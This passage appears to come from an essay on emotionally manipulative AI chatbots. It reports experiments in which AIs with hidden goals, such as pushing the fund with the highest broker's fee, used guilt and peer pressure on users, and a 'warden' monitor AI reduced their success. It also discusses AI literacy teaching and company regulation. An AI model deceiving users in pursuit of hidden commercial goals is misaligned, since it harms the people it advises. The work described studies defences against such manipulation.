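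In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden helped most with the investment decision and had no clear effect on hiring. The warden could also recognise emotional pressure. In the business scenario, it warned one user that the AI was using "guilt and peer pressure".

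The warden sometimes raised false alarms about honest AIs, and people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when the AI was honest. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that a share *m* of conversations is manipulative, and that preventing a bad decision is worth as much as losing a good one. The warden then does more good than harm if

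35 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m), or m > 20%

On these figures, a warden would do more harm than good unless at least one conversation in five was manipulative. In simulations with AI users, the false alarms were worse, and the same calculation puts the threshold at 40%. These thresholds are rough, because some of the "wrong" decisions were only cautious, such as sharing a single file instead of a folder, and a successful manipulation may do far more damage than a false alarm. Still, a warden seems worth using with companion apps that have a bad record, but not for spreadsheet help.

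The simulations also tested whether a warden has to be as capable as the system it watches. The manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. People who fear rapid gains in capability should find this encouraging, since the weaker, cheaper warden gave most of the protection. However, nobody had trained the manipulative models to get past a warden.

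The user then has to trust the warden and whoever supplies it. People in the experiment trusted it readily, rating it 3.9 out of 5, and a chatbot that gives private advice to people who trust it could manipulate them too. The company behind the companion would have little reason to supply a strict warden. An independent supplier would avoid that conflict of interest but would still read intimate conversations. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a warden may be more suspicious of some values or groups than of others. A small open-weight model on the user's phone would solve the privacy problem but not the bias. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open-weight model for their watchdog for this reason, but their prototype still ran on the researchers' server.

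### What AI literacy teaching covers now

Most official programmes teach how AI works, how to use it and when to doubt its answers. UNESCO's 2024 framework for students covers a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. The European Commission and OECD's 2025 draft framework for schools includes engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. A 2024 California law directs the state's curriculum advisers to consider adding AI literacy to several school subjects. The AI Act's original literacy requirement applied to the staff of companies that supply or use AI, not to the public. In 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic helped fund an academy, run with an American teachers' union, that trains teachers to use AI.

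Emotional influence isn't a main heading in either framework, although a teacher could include it under ethics. The emphasis on accuracy also appears in research. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) treats understanding and detecting hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence, as a core skill. This skill is worth teaching, but checking facts won't help a child decide whether to respond when a chatbot says "I need you." The study has children learn by designing a trustworthy chatbot, and this method would also suit lessons on emotional influence. A class could design a chatbot that lets people end a conversation, and discuss why a company might not want its chatbot to do that.

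### Who should carry the burden

The most serious objection to educating the public is that it makes users responsible for a problem that companies create. A company can remove a guilt-tripping reply once, whereas millions of users would have to resist it every time they saw it. The best warnings only halved persuasion. They may be least effective for lonely people, who need the most help but have more reason to answer a plea. A company could also use the lessons as an excuse, arguing that its users knew what they were dealing with.

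Because their own labels failed, Salvi and colleagues conclude that protecting consumers may require changing the systems. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, having independent auditors examine system prompts, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use.

The objection is convincing against education as a substitute for rules, but much weaker against education as an addition to them. Rules on companion apps don't reach a fraudster who runs a downloaded model, and no fraudster will publish the chatbot's instructions. A person who has learned to close the app without replying can do so with any chatbot, including one regulators have never heard of. Some of the measures also put most of the work on companies. If a company has to disclose what its chatbot has been told to achieve, it must write down those aims and auditors must check them,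 while the user only has to read a few lines.

Supporters of the deployment view can treat public education as a stopgap until companies have to drop the tactics it warns about. Supporters of the capability view have reason to want it permanently. But they should spend less on lists of tactics, which will go out of date, and more on wardens and habits that work whatever the chatbot says, such as asking a friend before sending money.
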